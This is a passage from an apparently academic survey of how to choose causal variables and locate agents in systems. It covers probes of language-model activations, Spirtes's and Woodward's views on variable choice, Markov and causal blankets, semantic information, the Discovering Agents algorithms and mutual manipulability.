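We could instead report how complex a map must be to reach a given score. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that the complexity of the simplest successful map partly reflects what the network has learned. But Sutter, Minder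 and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

A second response is to require that the map works in new cases. A lookup table may fail this test, because the theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work for others. Sutter, Yao and colleagues place themselves among several researchers who stress robustness and generalisation, including Geiger, Harding and Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). This is a stability requirement, since it assumes that the relations between good variables will hold when circumstances change.

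However, ordinary tests of generalisation are too easy. Untrained models got their high scores on examples held out of training. In another experiment, a map made Llama 3.1 judge a review's sentiment by whether it was about food or entertainment. Even when tested on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the map made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to its opposite. Testing on new words did not reveal the parasite feature, because those words also differed along the direction that separates food from entertainment. As with stability in general, adding cases helps only if they differ in a way that would break the spurious relation.

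A third response is to ask whether the network uses the variable in its ordinary operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points on the two-dimensional surface that each map had found, and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, activations from sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those from sentences with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the carry, activations from sums with a carry lay apart from those from sums without one, but both were in a region where the answer did not change. Only an intervention moved them to the regions where the answer rose or fell by 10.

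The researchers also removed the two dimensions the carry map relied on. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. This suggests the model hardly uses the carry map's dimensions for addition, though the researchers note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

This response assumes that a good variable lies on the path by which inputs normally affect outputs. It also separates explanation from control, which interventionists usually treat together. Intervening on a parasite feature changes the model's output, so the feature can be useful to someone who only wants control. But it doesn't explain why the model gives the output it does when nobody intervenes.

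Deciding that a feature is a parasite can still require judgement. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define one as a link between two directions that are causally independent in the network, but do not define this independence exactly. In the agreement example, they rely partly on our knowledge that gender has nothing to do with the number of an English verb. We often lack such knowledge about an unfamiliar system. A biologist might find that a combination of a bacterium's proteins varies with the sugar outside the cell, and that altering this combination changes how the bacterium swims. She would still need to check that sugar normally affects swimming through this combination before concluding that the bacterium uses it to track sugar.

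## Do the criteria select a single set of variables?

Two sets of variables can describe the same system equally well but imply different causal relationships. Suppose a light meter receives light from a lamp, X, and daylight from a window, e, which vary independently. The meter's reading is Y = X + e. A researcher who records X and Y will say that X causes Y and treat the daylight as noise.

We can also define V = Y − X. The pairs (X, Y) and (V, Y) contain the same information, because each can be calculated from the other. As long as nobody interferes with the meter, V equals the daylight, so a colleague who records V and Y can say that V causes Y and treat the light from the lamp as noise. Each model has one arrow, an equation of the same form, and noise that is independent of the cause. Observing the undisturbed system gives us no reason to prefer either.

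The models differ in what counts as an intervention on a single variable. Suppose the lamp gives 2 units of light and the window gives 1.

| What someone does | X | V | Y | Described with X and Y | Described with V and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | No intervention | No intervention |
| Turns the lamp up to 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Sets X to 4 | Sets Y to 5 and leaves V alone |
| Pushes the needle to 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Sets Y to 5 and leaves X alone | Sets V to 3 |

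"Setting Y to 5" therefore refers to a different action in each model. In the model with X and Y, it means pushing the needle, which changes both V and Y. In the model with V and Y, it means turning up the lamp.

Defining V by subtracting one variable from another doesn't make it more artificial than X, because someone who starts with V and Y would define X by subtraction too, as Y − V. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar symmetry famous with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. The date in its definition makes "grue" seem artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

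### The translation argument

In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers two particles that each stay in place unless someone moves them. We can describe them by their positions, P1 and P2, or by C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 while leaving D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. So intervening on one variable in either description means intervening on both variables in the other.

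What counts as changing one variable also depends on which others we list. We can illustrate another of Spirtes's examples with two coins on a table, where the variable C is whether the coins show different sides. If we also list the side that one coin shows, changing only C means turning over the other coin. If we list only C, we could change it by turning over either coin, so the intervention is ambiguous in the same way as one on total cholesterol.

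*Green and Grue Causal Variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the translation argument to linear structural equation models in general. Eberhardt takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no single correct set of causal variables, and considers whether a preference for simpler causal systems, or the possibility of intervening, can help us choose.

Simplicity does help us choose variables for the particles. If their positions are independent and have equal variance, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. They also have no common cause, because the positions make up C and D rather than cause them. Researchers usually assume that causally unconnected variables are independent, which is true of the positions but not of C and D. Spirtes also shows that a simple system in which one variable causes another can turn into a causal loop when we translate it into other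 variables. When he wrote, no known algorithm could reliably discover systems with both loops and correlated noise.

Independence does not always select one set of variables. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, prefer position and momentum to their sum and difference, on the grounds that the sum and difference are statistically dependent. This is often true of sums and differences. If two dice add up to 12, for example, their difference must be 0. But if two independent quantities follow normal distributions with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent. Spirtes points out that linear systems with normally distributed noise always have infinitely many sets of variables that pass this test.

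In the lamp example, the two models are equally simple until we add another variable, such as the electricity bill, which depends only on the lamp. The model with X and Y then needs two arrows, one from X to Y and one from X to the bill. The model with V and Y needs three, one from V to Y and one from each of them to the bill, because the lamp's output is Y − V. Raising V also raises Y, and its two effects on the bill cancel exactly. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume that such cancellations do not happen.

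If we replace the bill with the fading of a curtain, which depends only on daylight, the result reverses. Suppose people open and close the blinds but never touch the needle, so that V always equals the daylight. A model with V and Y then needs only two arrows, while a model with X and Y needs three and an exact cancellation. So which variables give the simpler model depends on what we want to explain.

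### Local interventions

The possibility of intervening helps us choose between models only if some interventions are harder to carry out than others. If people can turn up the lamp and can also push the needle, it does not favour either model of the lamp. In the particle example, we can move one particle without knowing where the other is, but changing C while leaving D alone requires moving both particles at once, by coordinated amounts. If the particles are far apart, nobody could do this reliably, because no signal could travel between them quickly enough to coordinate the movements.

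Spirtes grants that this might make the positions the right variables for the particles, but he doubts that the argument applies to most causal research. A prediction about the effect of setting C holds even if someone sets it by accident. Outside the laboratory, researchers often do not know which variable an action changes. A drug meant to control cholesterol might change the total without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. And many variables in psychology and the social sciences do not have separate locations. For instance, inflation and gross domestic product describe the same economy.

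Locality is more useful for finding an organism's boundary. The amount of a protein inside a bacterium and the amount of sugar outside it carry the same information as their sum and difference, but the sum and difference can't be assigned to either side of the membrane. An experimenter who can add sugar to the fluid without changing the amount of protein has a reason to treat the two amounts as separate variables.

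### Three sources of relativity

The best variables can depend on the target, on which interventions are possible, and on how we weigh criteria that conflict. Dependence on the target is the least troubling, because researchers with different targets are answering different questions. A researcher who studies electricity bills may choose different variables from one who studies curtains.

The possible interventions can affect which variables are best even when the target is the same, just as they affect which coarse models are exact abstractions. Suppose one room has a manual dimmer that sets the lamp to a chosen level whatever the weather. Turning it to 4 fixes X at 4. X and Y give the simpler description of this control, because with V and Y we would have to describe it as setting the reading to V + 4, which depends on the daylight. Another room has an automatic dimmer, which adjusts the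 lamp until the meter shows a chosen reading. V and Y give the simpler description here, because setting the dimmer to 5 fixes Y at 5 and leaves V alone, while the lamp's output depends on the daylight.

Conflicts between criteria are harder to resolve. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice 2024) lists seven criteria that Woodward proposed in 2016. Among other things, variables should have unambiguous effects, allow nearly deterministic causal relations, and figure in stable relations. One set of variables may not do best on every criterion.

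For example, suppose a lamp has an on/off switch and a dimmer with eight settings, and we want to explain its brightness. With an ordinary bulb, each setting gives a different brightness, so the dimmer offers up to 3 bits of control and the switch 1. With a bulb that cannot be dimmed, all eight settings give the same brightness, but the switch still works. Stability therefore favours the switch, which controls brightness wherever the dimmer does and in other circumstances too, while specificity favours the dimmer for its finer control.

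A model can include both the switch and the dimmer, so the conflict between stability and control matters only when we have to choose one variable. If a survey of thousands of homes has room for one question about lighting controls, that question should probably be about the switch. A photographer who knows which bulb she has will care more about the dimmer. Neither criterion determines how much stability to give up for another bit of control.

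### Can the choice still be objective?

Woodward accepts that the choice of variables depends on our aims, but he means broad aims such as causal explanation, not a researcher's fondness for certain variables. He thinks that once we have a specific enough aim, the system itself determines which variables serve it. Someone who wants only to predict storms may choose the barometer reading, while someone who wants to explain them chooses air pressure. They do not disagree about causes, because the forecaster is not making a causal claim.

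Woodward also argues that physics often explains why we can manipulate some variables and not others. People can measure and control a variable only if it is steady over the times and distances at which they act. The pressure of a gas is steady in this way, and the physics of gases explains why other quantities we might define are not. Similarly, thermodynamics distinguishes work from heat roughly by whether we can control the energy through a large-scale process. This distinction refers to what agents of our size can do, but we would not call it misguided for that reason.

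This is a good answer to the worry that variable choice is just a matter of taste. But the switch and the dimmer both explain the lamp's brightness, so asking for a "causal explanation" doesn't decide between them. We also have to say how widely the explanation should hold and how much control it should describe. Facts about the lamp then determine which variable better meets those requirements, but they don't determine which requirements we should set.

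Weinberger and colleagues describe features of the world that make causal reasoning possible. Many variables are statistically independent, we can often change one part of a system without changing the rest, and large-scale behaviour often does not depend on small-scale details. Physics helps explain the independence. Most things around us barely affect one another because forces weaken with distance, large objects are usually electrically neutral, and gravity between everyday objects is very weak.

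Whether we find this independence also depends on how we describe the system. In one of their examples, gravity may make the exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup depend very slightly on where its owner sits, but for practical purposes the cup's position on the desk doesn't depend on that. In another, farming may eventually change the climate, but its effect on rainfall over five years is small enough to ignore, so someone studying harvests over that period can treat rainfall as an outside influence.

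These features help explain why arbitrary variables usually work badly. They also depend on what our world happens to be like, and Weinberger and colleagues allow that some systems may lack so many of these features that causal analysis fails. But the features do not single out one set of variables. We could measure the cup's position to the nearest millimetre or the nearest centimetre, and either measurement would be independent of where the owner sits.

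### Are causal claims themselves relative?

Some interventionists hold that causation, like the choice of variables, is relative. On their view, whether one thing causes another depends on the set of variables we use. Exercise warms the body directly, but it also makes people sweat, which cools them. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. If our variables are only exercise and body temperature, no intervention on exercise changes the temperature. If we add sweating and hold it fixed, exercise raises the temperature. Organisms regulate themselves, so such cancellations may be common in them.

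Woodward counts exercise as a cause of body temperature as long as some set of variables reveals its influence. The relativist says exercise is a cause relative to the larger set that reveals this influence, but not relative to the smaller one. The relativist argues that we should be able to use causal claims to change things. Someone who knows only that exercise is a cause relative to some unspecified set doesn't know what else to hold fixed, so she can't use the claim to change anyone's temperature. Interventions also have to come from outside the system, so we have to decide where the system ends before we can ask what causes what within it.

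On this view, once we have chosen the variables, what happens under each intervention does not depend on us, so we cannot make whatever causal claims we like. The relativist and Woodward expect the same results from every experiment on exercise and sweating. They disagree about whether to call exercise a cause when we have left sweating out, and we can avoid the problem by stating what we are holding fixed.

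### Available measurements and available actions

Rice thinks Woodward's criteria are too narrow, because many models are not built to give causal explanations. He argues that scientists should give priority to whether they can build a workable model with the data, techniques and computing power they have. In his main example, ecologists modelled the spread of chronic wasting disease among mule deer. They divided the landscape into 30-by-30-kilometre blocks because the available data on deer movements were at that scale. They also chose variables that let them use an averaging technique already successful in physics. This technique cut the time needed to simulate one year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds.

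Rice concludes that we can usually say only that some variables are the best of those scientists can currently use to build a workable model. This caution is reasonable, but a variable can be available without being a good cause. Interventions on total cholesterol are ambiguous even in a clinic that can measure nothing else. This is compatible with Rice's view that availability limits the candidates and more specific aims then guide the choice among them.

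We could give available actions a larger role by starting with a list of elementary actions and choosing variables so that each action changes one variable directly and affects the others only through it. This would break many of the ties that translation creates, as it does in the rooms with the two dimmers. But then people with different controls should use different variables, which may seem to make the choice depend on the observer.

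Which variables are most useful depends on the observer's means, but not on her opinions. The people in the two rooms can agree on every line of the table above, and each can work out what the other's dimmer would do. Whether a dimmer is manual or automatic is a fact about how it works, and its owner can be wrong about it. If she buys a new dimmer, different variables may become more useful to her.

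It is difficult to decide which actions are elementary. Someone with a manual dimmer can adjust the lamp until the meter shows 5, which is what the automatic dimmer does. If we count everything she can achieve by combining actions, she has both kinds of control, and we are back to a tie. We could break the tie by counting only actions that need no information about the rest of the system, such as turning the lamp to 4. Bringing the reading to 5 would not count, because it requires information about the daylight.

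But this depends on what we count as the person's equipment. If it includes the automatic dimmer, she sets the reading directly, but if the dimmer is part of the system she acts on, she only turns a dial and the dimmer adjusts the lamp. So we have to draw a boundary between her and her surroundings before we can list her elementary actions. A method that chose variables to fit an agent's actions, and then used those variables to find the agent's boundary, would therefore be partly circular.

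## How do existing methods locate an agent among given variables?

Researchers have formalised four ways to find which of a system's given variables belong to an agent. We can look for variables that separate one part of the system from the rest, or build such variables by grouping histories that lead to the same predictions. We can also intervene, either by destroying a system's information about its surroundings to see whether the system survives, or by changing the consequences of its behaviour to see whether the behaviour changes.

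### Markov blankets

A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for another set Z if, given B, Z is conditionally independent of all the remaining variables, S. In symbols,

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

Pearl introduced the Markov blanket to identify which variables matter when we infer the values of others. In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

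In an invented model of a bacterium, sugar outside the cell affects its receptors, the receptors affect the level of an internal protein, and the protein makes the flagella rotate faster. The thickness of the fluid also affects the rotation speed. The protein's blanket consists of the receptors, the rotation speed and the thickness of the fluid. The thickness is included because slow rotation is weaker evidence of a low protein level if we know the fluid is thick.

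Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that aims to describe anything that persists over time. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, set out a version with internal variables z, boundary variables b and external variables s:

- ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise
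- db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise
- dz/dt = h(b, z) + noise

The inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, so their histories are independent given the boundary's whole history. They are usually not independent given only the boundary's present state. For example, if sugar arrived ten minutes ago and raised the protein level, but the receptors have since returned to their resting state, the protein level can still carry information about the sugar that is no longer in the receptors.

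In simple cases, the boundary divides into sensory variables, which affect the inside, and active variables, which affect the outside. We can then use the boundary's statistics to calculate the object's policy, which is how its actions depend on what it has sensed. Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries have the same statistics, whatever is inside them. They also note that the equations are symmetric, so the same statistics give a "policy" for the environment. The definition therefore doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the agent.

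### Detecting blankets that move

According to Beck and Ramstead, a Markov blanket indicates only one possible way to divide a system in two. If each element interacts with its neighbours, it has a blanket at every moment, so we need a further principle to select the blankets that matter.

Much of the earlier literature required a blanket to consist of the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this requirement excludes a flame moving along a fuse, and organisms that exchange matter with their surroundings, but allows any segment of the fuse to count as an object, whether or not it is burning. They instead prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

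Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time. The user also decides how many objects to allow for and how many dimensions to use in describing each part. The algorithm then fits a model with three features:

1. A few macrovariables summarise the environment, the boundary and the inside of each object. The environment and the inside cannot affect each other directly.
2. Each element has a label at each moment, and its measured values depend only on the macrovariables for the part named by its label.
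3. Labels can change, but an element cannot pass between the inside and the environment without first becoming part of the boundary.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the macrovariables, updating the model's equations as it goes. The researchers ran it at least ten times on each test system and kept the result with the best score. The score favours models that make the data probable without needless complexity. The algorithm outputs a label for every element at every moment and equations for the macrovariables.

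The test systems included a Newton's cradle with five balls, a burning fuse, and the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path circles one centre for a while and then switches to another.

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls in the middle of a collision | Stationary balls |
| Cradle, second most common result | Moving balls on one side | Stationary balls | Moving balls on the other side |
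| Fuse | Zone where fuel is burning | Front and back of that zone | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | Path near one centre | Path between the centres | Path near the other centre |

For the cradle, an older algorithm that looks for fixed blankets always found a single object around the middle ball, regardless of how the balls were moving. The new results are closer to how people see a cradle, but the two most common results classify the stationary balls differently. For the fuse, some runs labelled the burned part as the object, but these runs scored lower. The Lorenz attractor has only one moving point, so its labels distinguish periods of time, not an object from its surroundings.

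The fourth test was a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell. The researchers allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five. Two were the membrane before and after it grew rotating tails, two were the nucleus when loose and when compact, and one was the disordered state at the start. A biologist would probably count one membrane that changed. More importantly, the method doesn't distinguish agents from other objects, since it treats a flame and a cell the same way.

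### Is a blanket a boundary?

Bruineberg and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that being a blanket in a statistical model does not make something a physical boundary. In the bacterium, the protein's blanket includes the thickness of the fluid, which is not part of any membrane. If a biologist leaves the receptors out of her model, sugar becomes a direct cause of the protein and joins its blanket, although nothing in the cell has changed. As Beck and Ramstead summarise the criticism, finding blankets depends on substantial modelling decisions, and many interesting systems seem to have many blankets.

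Other critics argued that the free energy principle cannot describe flames or organisms because it assumed fixed blankets and a steady state. Beck and Ramstead reply that these problems disappear if we define blankets over whole histories and allow them to move. They claim that their simulations settle whether the framework can model such objects. The fuse example supports this claim, at least for a simulated flame.

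Beck and Ramstead respond to the worry about having too many Markov blankets by adding a preference for simple descriptions. But in doing so they concede much of what Bruineberg and colleagues say about models. They write that labelling something as an object gives it no special metaphysical status, and that good labels are useful for prediction, generalisation and compressing data.

Some philosophers go further and use Markov blankets to decide what belongs to a mind. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, for example, argues that the blanket around a mind forms through action and can come to include items in the environment. Suppose the simplest model of a forgetful man puts his notebook inside the blanket. The model's simplicity is a reason to use it, but we would need a further argument to conclude that the notebook is part of his mind.

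### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (2020) constructs the interface between two parts of a system instead of finding it among the given variables. The method starts with a given division into two parts, such as a cell and its surroundings, and a record of how both change over time. It groups histories of the surroundings that lead to the same predictions about the cell, and treats these groups as the values of a sensory variable. It then groups histories of the cell by what they predict about the surroundings, which gives an active variable. The system need not be in a steady state, and its future may depend on more than its present state.

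In this invented example, a researcher records whether sugar was low or high in each of the last two seconds and whether a bacterium then swims straight.

| Sugar in the last two seconds | Probability of swimming straight | Sensory value |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.5 | Not rising |
| Low, high | 0.9 | Rising |
| High, low | 0.5 | Not rising |
| High, high | 0.5 | Not rising |

Four histories reduce to two sensory values, and the researcher did not need to know anything about receptors. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) presents an earlier construction of this kind and points out that adding such sensory and active variables makes the interactions explicit without changing the system's dynamics. The variables may therefore not correspond to any particular part of the cell.

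The sensory variable partitions histories from observational data alone, so it can include spurious correlates, as in causal feature learning. If the researcher switches on an unrecorded lamp whenever she adds sugar, and the bacterium responds only to light, the method will still count rising sugar as a value of the sensory variable. *Causal blankets* therefore gives no guarantee about the effects of interventions when the data cover only part of the system. A causal blanket supports causal claims only if we can rule out hidden common causes on other grounds.

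Every division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket. We could divide the dish down the middle, cutting the bacterium in half, and still construct sensory and active variables for each side. So the existence of a causal blanket is no evidence that we have found an agent.

*Causal blankets* uses synergy to measure how badly a division suits this kind of description. Synergy is information that two parts provide together but neither provides alone. In an extreme case, each half of a system contains a coin, and at each step both coins turn to heads if they matched at the previous step and to tails otherwise. If the coins start as independent fair tosses, neither alone helps predict the next step, but the two together determine it. Describing one coin as sending a signal to the other would be misleading, because the effect of the "signal" depends entirely on the state of the coin that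 receives it.

### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing. They contrast a bird, which needs to know where it has hidden food, with a rock, for which most of the information its state carries about its surroundings makes no difference. They assume a division into a system X and an environment Y, a length of time, and a probability distribution over the starting states of X and Y.

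To test whether the information matters, we replace the starting distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which makes the two parts independent but leaves each part's own distribution unchanged. We then run the original and scrambled versions for the chosen time and compare the system's viability, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert define as minus the entropy of its final state. They reason that an organism can live in only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so if its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead.

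In their examples, moving rocks to different fields barely affects how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean under cool air barely affects how many survive the next hour. But birds moved to random forests cannot find the food they have hidden, so more of them die. By this test, information about the environment is valuable to birds but has little value for rocks or hurricanes, even though a hurricane, like a bird, depends on a constant supply of energy.

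An invented example shows how the measure works and one of its weaknesses. Food is equally likely to be in either of two places. A bird that looks in the right place ends up in a single healthy state, while one that looks in the wrong place starves and ends in one of several equally likely states. Scrambling gives every bird an even chance of finding the food.

| Bird | States after starving | Entropy, original | Entropy, scrambled | Value of the information |
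|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always looks in the right place | 8 | 0 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Always looks in the wrong place | 8 | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | −0.5 bits |
| Always looks in the wrong place | 2 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Information that a bird uses to its own harm should have a negative value, as it does in the second row. But in the last row, information that guarantees starvation has a positive value, because it makes the bird's final state more predictable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to be in a viable state. They mention using the probability of being in a viable state instead, but we would then have to specify the viable states, which is extremely hard even for a bacterium.

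We can also scramble only some of the information by grouping the environment's states and letting the system's state depend only on the group. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that we can preserve without changing the system's viability. In one of their examples, a system has 1 bit of information about where its food is and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. We can scramble the 1,000 bits, so it has 1 bit of semantic information. Like a proportional cause, the grouping keeps only the distinctions that matter to a particular target, which here is the system's own survival.

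Starting correlations matter less for a bacterium that keeps measuring the sugar around it. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a second version of the test that leaves the starting states unchanged and scrambles the information that arrives at each step.

All these measures depend on how we divide the system from its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we might choose this division, the length of time and the starting distribution objectively by maximising measures of semantic information, which might let us identify agents automatically. But maximising the total number of bits favours large systems. If two birds each need 1 bit about their own food, the pair treated as a single system has 2 bits and scores higher than either bird. Dividing by the total information would give the pair and each bird the same score, since all the information is useful in both cases.

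The test also assumes that the division stays the same. When a system grows by taking in new matter, its boundary moves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave such systems for future work.

### Discovering agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

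In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse should go right, but changing either number can change the best choice.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
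|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule for its choice, p for its position, and q for the cheese. To intervene on a mechanism, we change it in every trial so that the mouse can learn about the change, then observe the mouse's behaviour once that behaviour has settled. If we instead put the mouse on the left in a single trial, we change an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its rule.

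Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent, but an agent is an exception, because changing p or q also changes the mouse's decision rule.

The first algorithm takes experimental results for all the variables, including the mechanisms. For each pair, it checks whether changing one variable affects the other while interventions hold everything else fixed, and if so, it draws an arrow. It then looks at each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, and labels the arrow "terminal" if both of these conditions hold:

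1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
2. V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything.

The first condition picks out what an agent values for its own sake. The arrow from p to the decision rule fails this condition, because if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. The arrow from q meets it, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. This arrow also meets the second condition, because the mouse would stop adapting to the cheese's location if its choices didn't affect where the mouse ended up.

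A second algorithm, agency identification, uses these labels. If a terminal arrow points from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, then V is a decision and W is a utility, something the agent aims to promote through that decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The result is a game graph, a causal graph that marks each agent's decisions and utilities. For the mouse, the only decision is its choice and the only utility is whether it gets the cheese.

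A game graph does not separate the inside of an agent from the outside. If we added a variable for the activity of a neuron in the mouse's brain, the graph might show that the neuron affects the choice, but not that it is part of the mouse.

### What the theorems assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one decision that affects one of its utilities, and the decisions and utilities linked in this way all belong to a single agent.
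- Agents choose the best decision rule in every situation, whatever interventions we make on the mechanisms.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- We can intervene on a variable's mechanism to make the variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Two further theorems show that, under the same assumptions, translating a game graph into a graph of mechanisms and back returns the original game graph, and that the reverse round trip returns the original graph of mechanisms if one more condition holds. Every mechanism with incoming arrows from other mechanisms must have at least one such arrow that is terminal.

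Because of the fourth assumption, the main theorem shows only that the algorithms will find a system's agents if those agents are of the assumed kind and nothing else in the system adapts as they do. It does not show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the method will still find decisions, but may also label other variables as decisions.

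The first assumption excludes some important cases. In one example, a robot shares a utility with the human it helps but has to learn the human's preferences. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. So the method cannot yet find the boundary between agents with the same goal, though Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this. It can also miss an agent that influences its own utility only through how another agent responds to its policy.

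### The role of the variables and of the designer

*Discovering Agents* includes the example of a machine learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The algorithms find two agents. The critic aims to make accurate predictions, so it adapts if actions start to affect the world differently. The actor aims for a high prediction, so it does not adapt unless the critic does.

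If we leave out the critic and include only the action, the state and the reward, we describe the system as a single agent that acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this description and the one that includes the critic as accurate, although the one without the critic is less detailed. They reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward.

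They also show that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables we include. In their example, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a manufacturer builds it, and its readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
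| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues do not regard these results as contradictory. For example, when the blueprint is not among the variables, the thermometer's mechanism covers the whole process that produced the thermometer, including its design.

Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will not adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Likewise, a policy that a computer learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends and the policy is fixed, but the training process is.

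Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals, but it makes an organism's boundary harder to find. Suppose a bacterium has a fixed tendency to swim towards sugar, and the sugar becomes poisonous. The bacterium will not adapt, but over many generations natural selection may favour bacteria that swim away. By the same reasoning as for the thermostat, the agent would be the bacterium together with the evolutionary process that produced it.

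The method does not choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise researchers to include the things an agent might influence or value, and to make sure they know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. The values of each variable should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Variables can meet all these conditions at several levels of detail, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the choice of level may affect whether we find any agents.

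## Can interventions decide between rival boundaries?

Two engineers can agree on how a heating system works but disagree about whether the temperature sensor is part of the controller or something the controller uses. An experiment could settle this if being part of a system affected what happens when someone intervenes. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed such a test in 2007, called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part of a whole is a component of the mechanism for an activity if changing what the part does changes the activity, and changing the activity changes what the part does.

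Craver based the test on the practice of neuroscientists. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, illustrates it with two experiments on touch. In the 1960s, Mountcastle and colleagues vibrated the skin of awake monkeys and found cortical neurons that fired in time with the vibration. Romo and colleagues later trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses delivered directly to those neurons, and the monkeys did just as well. The neurons pass the test because engaging the monkeys in the task changes the neurons' activity, and changing that activity affects the monkeys' judgements.

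### Where does cognition end?

Some philosophers, including Andy Clark and David Chalmers, hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain, for example when someone multiplies large numbers with pencil and paper. Their critics say the pencil and paper only help a process that takes place in the brain. Kaplan proposes to settle such disputes by testing for mutual manipulability, because the test doesn't depend on any theory of what makes a process cognitive.

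Kaplan rejects Herbert Simon and John Haugeland's older criterion, which places boundaries where interactions are weak. A toaster depends heavily on the generator that supplies its current, but the generator is not part of the toasting mechanism. Blood flow in the brain follows neural activity so closely that brain scanners use it to detect that activity. But the extra blood arrives slightly after the activity, so Kaplan thinks preventing it would not change how someone performs a task. Strong interaction therefore doesn't distinguish components from background conditions or side effects.

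Kaplan applies mutual manipulability to several cases. In an example from Clark and Chalmers, Otto has a memory disorder and uses a notebook to find his way around New York.

| Candidate | Activity | Does changing the candidate change the activity? | Does the activity change the candidate? | Kaplan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Reaching for a target | Yes, people reach less accurately | No | Background |
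| Climbing surface | A gecko's grip | Yes, raising the surface's energy strengthens the grip | No | Background |
| Vortices made by a tuna's tail | Swimming | Probably, since muscle power alone can't explain the tuna's speed | Yes | Component |
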